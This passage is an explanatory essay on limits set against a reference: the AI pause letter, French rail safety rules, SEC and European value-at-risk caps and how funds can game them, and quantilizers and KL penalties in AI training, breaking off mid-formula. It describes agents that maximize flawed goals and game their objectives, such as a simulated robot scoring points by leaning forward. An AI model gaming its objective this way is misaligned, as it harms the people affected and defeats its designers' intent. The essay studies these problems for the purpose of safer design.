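# Limits on risk and capability measured against a reference, and how the reference can be gamed

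## What is a limit measured against a reference?

A rule that limits risk can set a fixed level, such as one death per million journeys. It can also limit a system by comparison with another system, an earlier version of the same system, or the world before the system arrived. Fund regulators and railway authorities use such comparisons, and AI companies and lawmakers have more recently begun using them.

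One early attempt in AI is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from new technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

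The letter does not define "more powerful". Power could mean a model's size, its exam scores, the range of jobs it can do or the damage it could cause, so a laboratory halfway through a training run could not tell from the text whether it had to stop. The institute responded to this objection nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure for the threshold. It also described the call as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Size is a different quantity from computation, and it is an imperfect measure of power because a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one.

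The laboratories did not pause, and their models surpassed GPT-4 long ago. The same wording would now apply to many ordinary new models, because its reference is still GPT-4 as it was in March 2023.

### The four parts

A limit measured against a reference, or *relative limit*, has four parts: the quantity measured, the *reference* the system is compared against, the form of the comparison, and the cap. If the quantity is *x* in the system under test and *r* in the reference, the comparison is either the ratio *x*/*r* or the difference *x* − *r*. The cap is the largest ratio or difference the rule allows. An *absolute limit* caps *x* directly, without a reference.

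The Future of Life Institute named GPT-4 as the reference but did not specify the quantity to compare. Its implicit cap was GPT-4's own level, which is a ratio of 1 or a difference of 0. European fund regulation specifies all four parts by limiting a fund's value-at-risk (a statistical estimate of possible loss) to twice that of a reference portfolio.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four possible references for an AI system: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date (for instance, with only the models available in 2023), the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They use the common term *marginal risk* for the difference in risk between a system and the chosen reference.

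A reference can also move. Many policies apply to "frontier" AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that an earlier version of this definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and a later version dropped "today's". Without that word, the reference rises as models improve.

### Fixed levels and comparisons

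Absolute limits are normal in older safety-critical industries. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

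People can understand limits like these without knowing anything about other aircraft or power stations. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of death knows roughly how safe a system must be to pass. A relative limit is less informative, because a system that is "no riskier than the old system" could be very safe or very dangerous, depending on the old system.

Whoever writes a relative limit must also choose whether to cap the ratio to the reference or the difference from it. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on marginal risk should use the difference. (They call this expressing the increase in "absolute" terms, but the limit is still relative in the sense used here because it needs a reference.) They give the example that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would be much worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. If heart attacks killed a million people a year and sharks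 killed ten, to use invented numbers, the same 1.05 cap on the ratio would allow 50,000 more deaths from heart attacks but only half a death more from shark attacks.

A difference cap has the opposite property. An allowance of 100 extra deaths a year would let shark deaths rise elevenfold but heart-attack deaths by only 0.01 per cent. If a death counts the same whatever its cause, this is the right result, and a ratio is hard to justify in a rule about harm to the public. Ratios make more sense where people have knowingly accepted the reference and want to stay in proportion to it, like an investor who chooses a fund because it resembles a stock index.

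### Why compare at all?

Although an absolute limit is more informative, people settle for a comparison mostly because nobody can estimate the absolute risk. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes from AI are rare and depend on context, and that there is little empirical evidence about them. They add that a comparison can still be meaningful when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to count, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgment. They also note that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points.

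The problem is not confined to catastrophes. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework for assessing marginal risk, describe four situations in which an evaluator has no correct answers to check a system against:

- The answer is unknowable. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.
- It comes late. Fraud by an approved supplier may surface only years afterwards.
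- It costs too much, as when a reliable verdict on one document would take three experts five hours each.
- Somebody withholds it, for instance an organisation that would rather not track how accurate its human reviewers are.

In their worked case, two people at an organisation independently score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if the weighted totals differ by too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the two scorers with a language model. It has no record of which past scores were right, so it cannot compute an error rate for the people or the model. It can still compare the two arrangements on things it observes, such as how much the scores change when someone rewords an application.

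Chen and colleagues have to assume that the existing all-human arrangement carries a tolerable risk. They acknowledge that the grounds for this are usually weak, and that people accept such systems because nothing has gone badly wrong or because no better alternative exists. The comparison still depends on a judgment about acceptable risk, but that judgment is now about the reference, and someone may have made it long ago or never made it explicitly.

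### When the error cancels

The case for comparison has a simple mathematical core. Suppose a test gets every risk wrong by the same unknown factor *b*. The true values are *x* and *r*, and the test gives *bx* and *br*. Then

*bx* / *br* = *x* / *r*

and the ratio is exactly right, although both measurements are wrong and nobody knows by how much. The same reasoning makes a ratio indifferent to units. Going from risk per hour to risk per year multiplies both numbers by the same amount.

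Now let the factors differ, *b*ₓ for the system and *b*ᵣ for the reference. The measured ratio becomes

(*b*ₓ / *b*ᵣ) × (*x* / *r*)

so the result is off by the ratio of the two errors. Large errors do no damage if they are equal, and modest ones can reverse the verdict if they are not. A developer who wants to pass gains equally from a test that understates its own system's risk and from one that overstates the reference's.

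Taking a difference removes a shared added error *c*, since (*x* + *c*) − (*r* + *c*) = *x* − *r*, but it does not remove a shared factor *b*, since *bx* − *br* = *b*(*x* − *r*) still depends on the unknown *b*. The added error does distort a ratio, because a positive *c* pulls the ratio towards 1 and makes the two systems look more alike than they are.

In the table's invented example, the true risk is 6 deaths per year for the new system and 4 for the reference. The new system should fail all three tests.

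| Estimates for system and reference | Absolute: cap of 1 | Ratio: cap of 1.2 | Difference: cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 (the truth) | 6, fails | 1.5, fails | 2, fails |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (both a tenth of the truth) | 0.6, passes | 1.5, fails | 0.2, passes |
| 16 and 14 (both too high by 10) | 16, fails | 1.14, passes | 2, fails |
| 0.6 and 0.8 (a tenth and a fifth of the truth) | 0.6, passes | 0.75, passes | −0.2, passes |

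The heart-attack example is a reason to cap the difference, but the cancellation of a shared factor is a reason to cap the ratio. An unknown factor is a natural way to describe ignorance about catastrophic risk, where an estimate may be ten times too high or too low. Such an error distorts the difference, which measures how much extra harm to expect.

One way to avoid this problem is to check only whether the new system is worse than the reference. Multiplying both risks by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to both, never changes which is larger, so a cap of "no more than the reference" survives both kinds of shared error. It also needs only a ranking, not a scale. EU rules on AI use this form when they relieve a developer of some duties for a model no more capable than one already judged safe. However, such a rule cannot allow a small increase in risk in exchange for a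 large benefit, or measure how much worse a failing system is. It also gives no protection when the errors differ, as the last row of the table shows.

Shared errors are plausible when one team runs the same test on two similar systems under the same conditions, but much less plausible when the two estimates come from different sources. A company that judges another company's model from its public documents may get an incomplete picture, as Williams and colleagues warn, or figures from tests that are not comparable with its own.

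### An older rule: at least as good as what exists

European transport regulation has a "no worse than" limit called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes growing attention to a stricter limit, "positive risk balance", which requires an automated driving system to perform statistically better than human drivers.

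French law includes a limit of this kind, called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "at least equivalent overall"). It has applied to urban guided transport, such as metros and trams, since a decree of May 2003, according to an early guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. The current decree requires the overall safety of a new system to be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of comparable systems, taking account of changes in good engineering practice and of operating experience. A new tramway that matched a twenty-year-old one in every respect would therefore still have to take account of what engineers have learned since.

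The guide now in force, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), uses detailed rules to give "at least equivalent" a definite meaning. Comparison with an existing system is one of three ways to demonstrate safety, along with applying a technical standard and explicitly analyzing the risks. Project teams use comparison when no suitable standard exists. The reference must have at least two years of operation and no safety defect exposed by an accident or near-accident. Teams must also compare a metro with a metro and a tram with a tram.

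STRMTG also limits the meaning of "overall". A team may not offset a weakness on collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with gains on individual ones, such as a train striking a pedestrian. It also may not count the safety benefit of travellers switching from cars to the new line. STRMTG excludes that argument because it would lower the safety of future systems. Road travel would in effect become part of the reference, so a rail system could pass even if it were much less safe than existing ones.

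A relative limit needs an exception because a new technology may have no predecessor to compare it with. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the rule to automated road transport, where the law lets a developer establish the level of safety through a dedicated study once it has shown that no comparable system exists.

STRMTG says that the reference sets the level of safety to reach, and that equivalence to an unsatisfactory system cannot justify putting a new one into service. These points raise two questions, and the worth of any relative limit depends on the answers. The first is what we can learn from a pass about the actual risk, given that the reference may be dangerous and the two measurements may not share their errors. The second is who controls the reference, which could be the regulator, a third party, or the company that has to pass.

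## How is relative value-at-risk calculated?

To limit leverage, European and American regulators cap an investment fund's value-at-risk (VaR) at twice that of its reference portfolio. A fund is leveraged when its investors gain or lose on more assets than their own money would buy. It can get leverage by borrowing or by using derivatives, contracts such as futures and options whose value depends on the price of something else.

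Adding up the value of the assets that a fund's derivatives refer to would be simpler than calculating value-at-risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American funds, proposed a limit based on this total in 2015 and later dropped it. *Use of Derivatives by Registered Investment Companies and Business Development Companies* (2020), which sets out the SEC's final rule, explains that the SEC dropped the limit because two derivatives can refer to the same value of assets and carry very different risks, and because a fund that hedges with derivatives may hold a great many of them while running little risk.

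### What VaR measures

Let *L* be the loss on a portfolio over a set period, as a share of its value, with a gain counting as a negative loss. The VaR at confidence level *α* is the smallest number *ℓ* for which

P(*L* ≤ *ℓ*) ≥ *α*

With *α* at 99%, VaR is the loss that the portfolio should exceed in no more than one period out of a hundred. In the SEC's example, a fund has a 99% VaR of $100, so its model estimates that it will lose no more than $100 in 99% of periods. VaR doesn't measure how far losses will exceed $100 in the other 1%.

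The European guidelines come from the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), the forerunner of the European Securities and Markets Authority. *Guidelines on Risk Measurement* (CESR, 2010) describes VaR as the "maximum potential loss" at a given confidence level. The phrase is easy to misread because losses can exceed the VaR, and CESR adds that such a loss could be catastrophic.

Relative VaR is then

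relative VaR = VaR(fund) / VaR(reference)

and a fund passes if the result is no more than 2, or 200%. CESR writes the same condition as a percentage excess: the fund's VaR may exceed the reference's by at most 100%.

Borrowing affects the ratio because the two VaRs have different denominators. The SEC measures a fund's VaR as a percentage of its net assets, which are what would be left for investors after the fund paid its debts. It measures the reference portfolio's VaR as a percentage of that portfolio's value. Suppose a fund has $100 from investors, borrows $50 and puts all $150 into a stock index with a VaR of 10%. The fund's VaR is $15, or 15% of the investors' $100. If the index is also the reference, the fund's relative VaR is 15% divided by 10%, or 150%.

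### From price data to a ratio

A fund's risk staff estimate how much the fund's current positions could lose. The SEC considers the fund's own past returns unsuitable for this, because the fund may have held different investments when it earned them. For the estimate, the staff need a confidence level, a holding period and a stretch of market history.

Both regimes use a 99% confidence level and a horizon of 20 trading days, or about a month. Firms commonly calculate VaR at 95% or 99% and over 10 or 20 days, and the SEC chose the higher figures to capture rarer and larger losses. It requires at least three years of market data. CESR asks for at least one year, or less if prices have become much more volatile. A short window picks up new conditions quickly, but a calm year can make a risky portfolio look safe. Better Markets, an advocacy group, wanted the American minimum to be five years.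 The SEC refused because funds with newer kinds of investment might not find that much data.

Even three years is thin. It contains about 750 trading days, or 37 separate 20-day periods, and 1% of 37 is less than half an observation. AQR, an investment firm, raised this problem in its comments to the SEC. One way round it is to let the periods overlap, so that a new one starts every day. Another is to calculate something easier and scale it up:

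VaR(20 days) ≈ √20 × VaR(1 day)

VaR(99%) ≈ (2.326 / 1.645) × VaR(95%)

The 99th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 2.326 and 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. The scaling is accurate only if returns are normal and each day's return is independent of the last. The SEC accepts both techniques.

CESR also lets a fund run the whole test at a confidence level as low as 95% or over a shorter holding period. A fund on the absolute test must then lower its cap, from 20% of net assets to about 7% if it uses 95% and five days. The relative cap stays at 200%, because the same scaling applies to both VaRs and cancels out in their ratio.

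What remains is to turn the data into a distribution of possible losses, and there are three common methods:

- Historical simulation applies past market movements to today's portfolio and ranks the results. Three years of data give 731 overlapping 20-day periods, so the 99% VaR is the eighth-worst result. Most of the worst eight may come from a single crash.
- A parametric model estimates average returns, volatilities and correlations, assumes a distribution (often the normal one) and calculates the percentile with a formula. It is quick, but it can mislead when a fund holds options, whose value does not move in proportion to the underlying price.
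- Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of random market movements from an assumed distribution and revalues the portfolio for each. It copes with options but takes more computing time.

To save money, the SEC lets an American fund use one method to calculate VaR for its own portfolio and another for the reference. A fund with many options may need a Monte Carlo model, while past index levels are enough for the index. The fund managers who commented on the point agreed with the SEC. But the two VaRs may then have different errors, which would not cancel out when the VaRs are compared.

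CESR requires someone independent of the VaR model's builders to validate it. The SEC considered requiring outside validation and decided the benefit might not justify the expense. CESR also requires backtesting, in which the fund compares each day's VaR with its gain or loss the next day. Over 250 trading days, a correct 99% model should produce about 2.5 losses larger than the VaR. If there are more than four, senior management must be told, and a regulator can order the fund to multiply its VaR by a correction factor or stop using the model. This backtest covers only the fund's own VaR, so it would not reveal an overstated VaR for the reference.

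### A worked example

Suppose returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. A portfolio with annual volatility *σ* (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) then has a 99%, 20-day VaR of

VaR = 2.326 × *σ* × √(20/252)

where 252 is roughly the number of trading days in a year. For a reference with a volatility of 16%,

2.326 × 0.16 × 0.282 = 0.105

or 10.5%. A 200% cap allows the fund a VaR of about 21%. A fund with a volatility of 50% has a VaR of 32.8%, so its relative VaR is 3.1 and it fails.

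The confidence level and the holding period cancel, so dividing 50 by 16 gives the same answer. With normal returns, the relative test is a cap on volatility, here 32%. The result is the same whether the fund reached 50% by using derivatives to hold 3.1 times the index or by buying a few very volatile shares without leverage.

The 16% figure is realistic for American shares. SEC staff used historical simulation to calculate the VaR of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1957 to June 2020. The VaR averaged about 10.5%.

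### The European rule

UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities) are funds that follow a common set of EU rules. A fund with simple derivatives can convert each derivative into an equivalent holding of the underlying asset and add up the results. CESR requires a more advanced method, such as VaR, if the fund makes more than negligible use of complex strategies or exotic derivatives, or if the simple method misses much of the market risk. CESR (2010) reported that respondents to its consultation broadly supported this approach.

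A fund that uses VaR to measure its risk can choose the relative test, with its 200% cap, or an absolute test that caps VaR at 20% of net assets. CESR considers the relative test suitable for a fund that measures itself against an unleveraged benchmark, because investors probably know the benchmark and have some idea of its risk. The absolute test suits a fund that aims for a fixed return whatever the market does. The fund must be able to justify its choice, and it cannot switch from the absolute test to the relative one just because it has exceeded the absolute cap.

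The reference portfolio must be unleveraged. It must also be free of derivatives, unless the fund bets on some prices falling (a long/short strategy) or hedges currencies. The portfolio's risk profile should be "very close, if not identical" to the fund's own. The fund can build the portfolio from market indexes, its target allocation, its recent holdings or a statistical analysis of its own market risks. If several portfolios are suitable, the fund should choose the one with the lowest risk, so a fund invested in calmer markets cannot use an index of emerging-market shares. CESR expected these criteria to address the danger of funds constructing their references to game the result.

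### The American rule

Under section 18 of the Investment Company Act of 1940, a US mutual fund with $100 of its own can borrow at most another $50 from a bank. Rule 18f-4 sets a comparable limit on derivatives, and the SEC (2020) gave funds until 19 August 2022 to comply. Funds whose derivatives exposure stays within 10% of net assets are exempt from the rule's VaR test.

The SEC allows a fund to use two kinds of reference. One is an index, which must be unleveraged and reflect the markets or asset classes in which the fund invests. An index that tracks twice the return of the S&P 500 does not qualify, but an index may contain derivatives if they do not multiply its returns. The fund's derivatives risk manager, an officer whom the board appoints, must approve the index, review it periodically and explain any change to the board.

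An affiliate of the fund, its investment adviser or its principal underwriter (the firm that distributes the fund's shares) may not supply the index, and neither the fund nor the adviser may have asked somebody else to create it. These restrictions do not apply if the index is widely recognised and used. The adviser may also blend several indexes if each one qualifies.

Several firms objected to this ban. BlackRock, an asset manager, argued that a custom index should be acceptable if the outside provider has sole discretion over its contents. Morningstar, which sells indexes, said that providers design their methods independently and that the ban could entrench the biggest providers. Nuveen, another asset manager, warned that funds would have to use broad indexes that poorly match their portfolios, which could make the test too strict for some funds and too lax for others. The SEC kept the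 ban, citing "gaming" concerns. It made one exception, for funds whose stated objective is to track an unleveraged index or a multiple of one. These funds must use that index, whoever made it. This provision later featured in a dispute over funds with three to five times leverage.

An actively managed fund can instead compare itself with its own "securities portfolio", which is everything it holds except derivatives. Invesco, an asset manager, had asked for this option because a fund's own holdings may represent its unleveraged portfolio better than any index. The comparison shows how much risk the derivatives add. But the fund chooses everything in this reference, and the SEC recognized that a fund might hold a few highly volatile securities just to allow itself more leverage. The SEC therefore requires the securities portfolio, like an index, to reflect the markets in which the fund invests,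 directly or through derivatives.

A fund must run the test at least once every business day. If the fund fails, it must come back under the cap promptly, in a way that serves its shareholders' interests. If it is still over the cap after five business days, it must also report to its board and, confidentially, to the SEC. There is no fixed deadline for compliance, because a deadline could force the fund to sell at very low prices.

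| | CESR guidelines, 2010 | SEC Rule 18f-4, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cap | 200% | 200%, or 250% for closed-end funds with preferred stock |
| Absolute cap | 20% of net assets | 20%, or 25% for the same closed-end funds |
| Least market history | 1 year | 3 years |
| Choice of test | The fund decides and justifies its choice | Relative, unless no reference is appropriate |
| Affiliated or custom index | No express ban | Banned, unless widely used or tracked by the fund |
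| Independent check of the model | Required | Not required |

The higher caps are for closed-end funds, which have a fixed number of shares. The 1940 Act lets them raise extra money through preferred stock, which can use up much of the ordinary cap before they buy any derivatives.

### Why the American caps rose

The SEC's 2019 proposal set the relative cap at 150%, a figure that came from the borrowing rule. If a fund borrows $50 on top of its own $100 and invests all $150 in the same way as its reference, its VaR is 150% of the reference's.

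Many commenters, including BlackRock and Vanguard, asked for a 200% limit. They pointed out that the borrowing rule counts only borrowing, while VaR reflects everything a fund owns. Some gave examples of funds that used no derivatives but had a VaR at least 120% of their index's. Managers of bond funds were especially concerned, because the index may have so little volatility that a modest difference in holdings raises the ratio sharply. Commenters also wanted to use the same systems for their American and European funds, and the European limit was already 200%.

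The SEC agreed. It also acknowledged that, because of its ban on custom indexes, a fund with a broad public index as its reference is more likely to exceed the index's VaR merely through its choice of securities. This was one of its reasons for a looser cap. A fund whose unleveraged holdings closely match its reference can use the extra room for leverage, and the ratio does not show whether a fund used the room that way or needed it because its holdings differ from the reference.

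The absolute cap also rose, from 15% to 20%. The SEC derived both figures from the S&P 500's historical average VaR of 10.5%, multiplying it by about one and a half for the lower cap and two for the higher one. The absolute cap was therefore also based on a reference, but one that stayed fixed as the market changed. AQR objected to the 15% cap because the index would have exceeded it for nearly three years around the financial crisis of 2008–2009. Two years after the crisis, a fund as risky as the index would still have had to cut its risk by 32%. The index would at times have exceeded even the 20% cap, since SEC staff found that its VaR had once reached 22.9%.

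### When an American fund may use the absolute test

AQR, BlackRock and Vanguard were among the firms that wanted a free choice between the relative and absolute tests. The SEC made the relative test the default and used the example of a short-term bond fund to explain why. If the fund's reference had a VaR of 4%, the relative test would let the fund's VaR reach 8%, while an absolute cap of 20% would let it reach five times the reference's VaR. Investors who chose the fund for its steadiness would not expect that much risk, and in the SEC's view a warning in the fund's documents would not solve the problem.

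A fund may use the absolute test only if its derivatives risk manager reasonably determines that no index or securities portfolio would be an appropriate reference. The SEC describes several types of fund that could meet this condition. One moves its money between markets so often that the right index keeps changing. Another combines bets on rising prices with bets on falling ones, so the index for its market does not represent its risks. A third invests almost entirely through derivatives and otherwise holds cash. Its securities portfolio would have a VaR close to zero, so almost any strategy would fail a relative test that used this portfolio as the reference.

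### Direction does not count

VaR measures the size of possible losses but does not measure when they happen. A fund that is short its own reference gains 1% whenever the reference loses 1%, and vice versa. If returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, gains and losses of any given size are equally likely, so the fund and the reference have the same VaR and the ratio is 1.

An investor who expected something like the reference would be badly surprised. The gap between the two returns is −*R* − *R* = −2*R*, where *R* is the reference's return, so the VaR of the return difference is twice the reference's VaR. In general, if the volatilities are *σ*₁ for the fund and *σ*₂ for the reference and their correlation is *ρ*, the volatility of the return difference is

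√(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

Relative VaR uses *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ but not *ρ*. The table takes the reference from the worked example, with its VaR of 10.5%.

| Fund | Relative VaR | VaR of the return difference |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the reference itself | 1 | 0% |
| Equally volatile, uncorrelated with the reference | 1 | 14.8% |
| Short the reference | 1 | 21.0% |
| Holds twice the reference | 2 | 10.5% |

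The fund with twice the reference only just passes, yet it stays closer to the reference than the short fund, which passes comfortably.

Neither regime calculates the VaR of the return difference. CESR addresses the problem when the fund selects its reference. It requires the two risk profiles to be nearly identical and forbids a long/short fund from using a long-only benchmark. This safeguard depends on someone's judgment that the risk profiles are alike. The American rule accepts the result for some funds. An inverse fund, which promises the opposite of an index's return, must use that index as its reference, and SEC staff assumed in their estimates that every leveraged or inverse fund with exposure up to 200% would pass. This is consistent with a rule about leverage, because a fund with a short position in an index equal to its net assets has no more exposure than a fund that holds the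 index.

### Losses beyond the percentile

Suppose a fund holds the reference's assets and also sells insurance against a rare event. In any 20-day period, there is a 0.5% chance that the event happens and the fund loses 80% of its value. Otherwise, the fund behaves like the reference. Because the chance of the event is below 1%, the 80% loss lies beyond the cutoff used to calculate VaR. The fund's VaR is 11.6% and the reference's is 10.5%, so the ratio is 1.1 and the fund passes easily. Its VaR would be the same if the loss were 40% or 100%.

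CESR warned in 2010 that arbitrage funds, which try to profit from small price gaps by pairing opposite positions, can have high leverage and a low VaR until both sides of the trade lose money at once. One commenter told the SEC that a VaR limit might even encourage managers to seek strategies that are extremely risky in unlikely conditions, since these use little of the limit.

The usual alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. It is about 46% for the insurance-selling fund and about 12% for the reference, so a ratio of expected shortfalls would be almost 4. Better Markets suggested adding this measure or "stressed" VaR, which uses data from a past crisis. The SEC declined to require either and chose to rely on the stress tests that funds must run at least weekly under the same rule. Expected shortfall averages a few extreme observations and can jump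 when one of them enters or leaves the data, and stressed VaR requires the fund to have complete data from a crisis.

Expected shortfall probably would not have solved the problem either. If the disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening in each 20-day period, there is about an 83% chance that a three-year window does not contain it. A historical simulation of market moves from a window without the disaster would show nothing unusual, whichever statistic the fund calculated from it. In that case, somebody has to imagine the event and add it to the model or the stress test.

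A fund that fails at one confidence level can pass at a lower one. If the insurance-selling fund instead had a 3% chance of losing 40%, its relative VaR would be 3.8 at 99% and it would clearly fail. At 95%, which CESR permits with the cap unchanged, its relative VaR would be 1.2 and it would pass. The scaling factor cancels only when both portfolios have the same shape of distribution, which a fund that sells insurance and an index do not. Both regulators require the model to capture the risks of options and similar contracts, so a supervisor could object to the fund's method, but the ratio alone would give the supervisor no reason to check it.

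### A cap that moves with the market

The relative cap is 200% of the reference's VaR, so the VaR it permits rises and falls with the reference's. SEC staff found that the VaR of the S&P 500 was 4.1% for much of early 1994, but 22.9% from late 1987 to the third quarter of 1990, while the three-year window still included the crash of October 1987. A fund with the index as its reference could have had a VaR of up to 8.2% in the calm period and 45.8% in the turbulent one.

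The SEC considers it a merit that the relative limit moves with the reference's VaR. When markets become more volatile, a fund's VaR rises even if the manager has done nothing. Under an absolute cap, that rise alone could put the fund out of compliance, although its leverage had not changed, and the fund would have to reduce its positions while prices were falling. Under the relative test, the reference's VaR should rise too. The SEC also argues that leverage can only be measured against an unleveraged portfolio, so a fixed cap on VaR would not capture the leverage the SEC wants to limit.

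Its staff's estimates suggest that the protection is incomplete. They compared funds with the benchmarks in their prospectuses, since the funds had not yet chosen their references. With data from the three calm years to December 2018, no fund's VaR exceeded 200% of its benchmark's. With data to June 2020, which included the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, 383 of about 2,700 funds exceeded that limit. The staff attributed this to the volatility combined with differences between the funds' holdings and their benchmarks. The ratio holds steady under stress only if the VaRs of the fund and the reference change in proportion, and many evidently did not. Of the 383 funds, 351 had a VaR below 20% and would have met the absolute cap.

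The argument also depends on the limit's purpose. If a fund holds the same assets as its reference, the test caps its leverage at two whatever the market conditions, as the SEC intended. For an investor who cares how much the fund could lose in a month, the same test became more than five times as permissive between its strictest and loosest points.

The SEC took that second view when it considered the absolute test. AQR had proposed letting funds on that test exceed the 20% limit whenever 150% of the S&P 500's current VaR was higher than 20%. The SEC refused, partly because the index might be unrelated to the fund's holdings, and partly because the change could let funds add substantial risk when market risk was already high. The second objection applies to every fund on the relative test, although the first does not apply to a fund with a well-matched reference.

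## What does passing a relative limit say about actual risk?

The insurance-selling fund passed its value-at-risk test because its possible disaster lay beyond the percentile the test compared. A comparison that covered every harmful event would have revealed that risk. It would also have set an upper bound on the harm from any system that passed, provided the reference's expected harm was known.

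### The multiplication bound

Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that a system produces the outcome *y*, *R*(*y*) the probability that its reference does, and *h*(*y*) the harm from that outcome, which is zero or more. Suppose no harmful outcome is more than *c* times as likely with the system as with the reference, so *P*(*y*) ≤ *c* × *R*(*y*). Multiply both sides by *h*(*y*) and add up over all outcomes:

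Σ *P*(*y*) *h*(*y*) ≤ *c* × Σ *R*(*y*) *h*(*y*)

The left side is the system's expected harm, and the right side is *c* times the reference's.

With *c* = 2, if the reference has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the system can have a chance of up to two in a million. If the reference's chance is one in a hundred, the system's can be up to two in a hundred. Two systems could therefore pass the same test with the same cap even though one is 10,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as the other.

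This result holds for any *h*, so people can use it without putting a number on the harms or agreeing on how bad an outcome would be. But the cap has to hold for every harmful outcome separately. If one outcome were three times as likely with the system as with the reference, a person who cared only about that outcome would face three times the expected harm, even if a cap of 2 held for everything else. A harmful outcome that never happens with the reference must never happen with the system either, since twice zero is zero.

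Few practical tests compare each outcome with the reference separately. Most compare a total, such as deaths per year, so they limit only the harm included in that total.

### Quantilizers

In AI research, the multiplication bound is the idea behind the quantilizer, a software agent design that Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that does great damage, because its goal leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

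A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. This raises the probability of each action in that fraction from *R*(*a*) to *R*(*a*)/*q* and lowers the rest to zero. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, so the multiplication bound applies with *c* = 1/*q*. Picking from the top 10% therefore leads to at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% to at most 100 times.

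Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, and the highest-scoring plan is a disaster. The person picks it once in 10,000 times, and a pure maximizer picks it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it picks the disaster once in 100 times. This is exactly 100 times as often as the person does, so the bound can't be any tighter.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows why *h* must never be negative. He splits an action's true value into the part the designer wrote into the goal and the part the designer left out. He assumes that the trusted distribution loses at most *k* on average on the part left out. If that part can only be harm, a quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q* on it. If it can also be a benefit, benefits can offset a great deal of harm in the average. Suppose half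 the actions do hidden good worth 100 and the other half do equal hidden damage. The trusted distribution's average loss is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = ½ might pick only from the damaging half and lose 100 every time. Anyone assessing a reference therefore has to add up its harms before subtracting any benefits.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although its real task was to stay up and travel. In all three games, quantilizers did better on the real task than agents that maximized the flawed goal. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These results are compatible with the theory, which only limits how much worse than the reference a system can be. The 1/*q* cap also held only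 roughly, because Carey's agents learned from a sample of human play and approximated its top fraction.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, raises two objections. Someone must estimate the trusted distribution's expected error, and it is unclear how. Whoever sets the acceptable risk can also keep raising it to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

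MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/*q* compounds with each step. If a disaster takes three bad choices in a row and the reference makes each of them 1% of the time, the reference causes the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with a factor of 10 at each step could make each bad choice 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts. To keep the overall factor at 10, the designer would have to apply the cap to whole sequences of choices.

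### A cap on average divergence

Developers of language models commonly use a different kind of cap. After a model has learned to imitate text, they train it further with reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. To keep it from drifting too far, they penalize it for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

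KL(*P*‖*R*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln(*P*(*y*) / *R*(*y*))

The fraction is the same ratio that the multiplication bound caps. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over what the system actually does, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Because it is an average, the divergence can stay small even when one ratio becomes very large.

Take an event that has a probability of *r* = one in a million with the reference. The cheapest way to raise its probability to *p* is to leave all other outcomes in their old proportions, and the divergence is then

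*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

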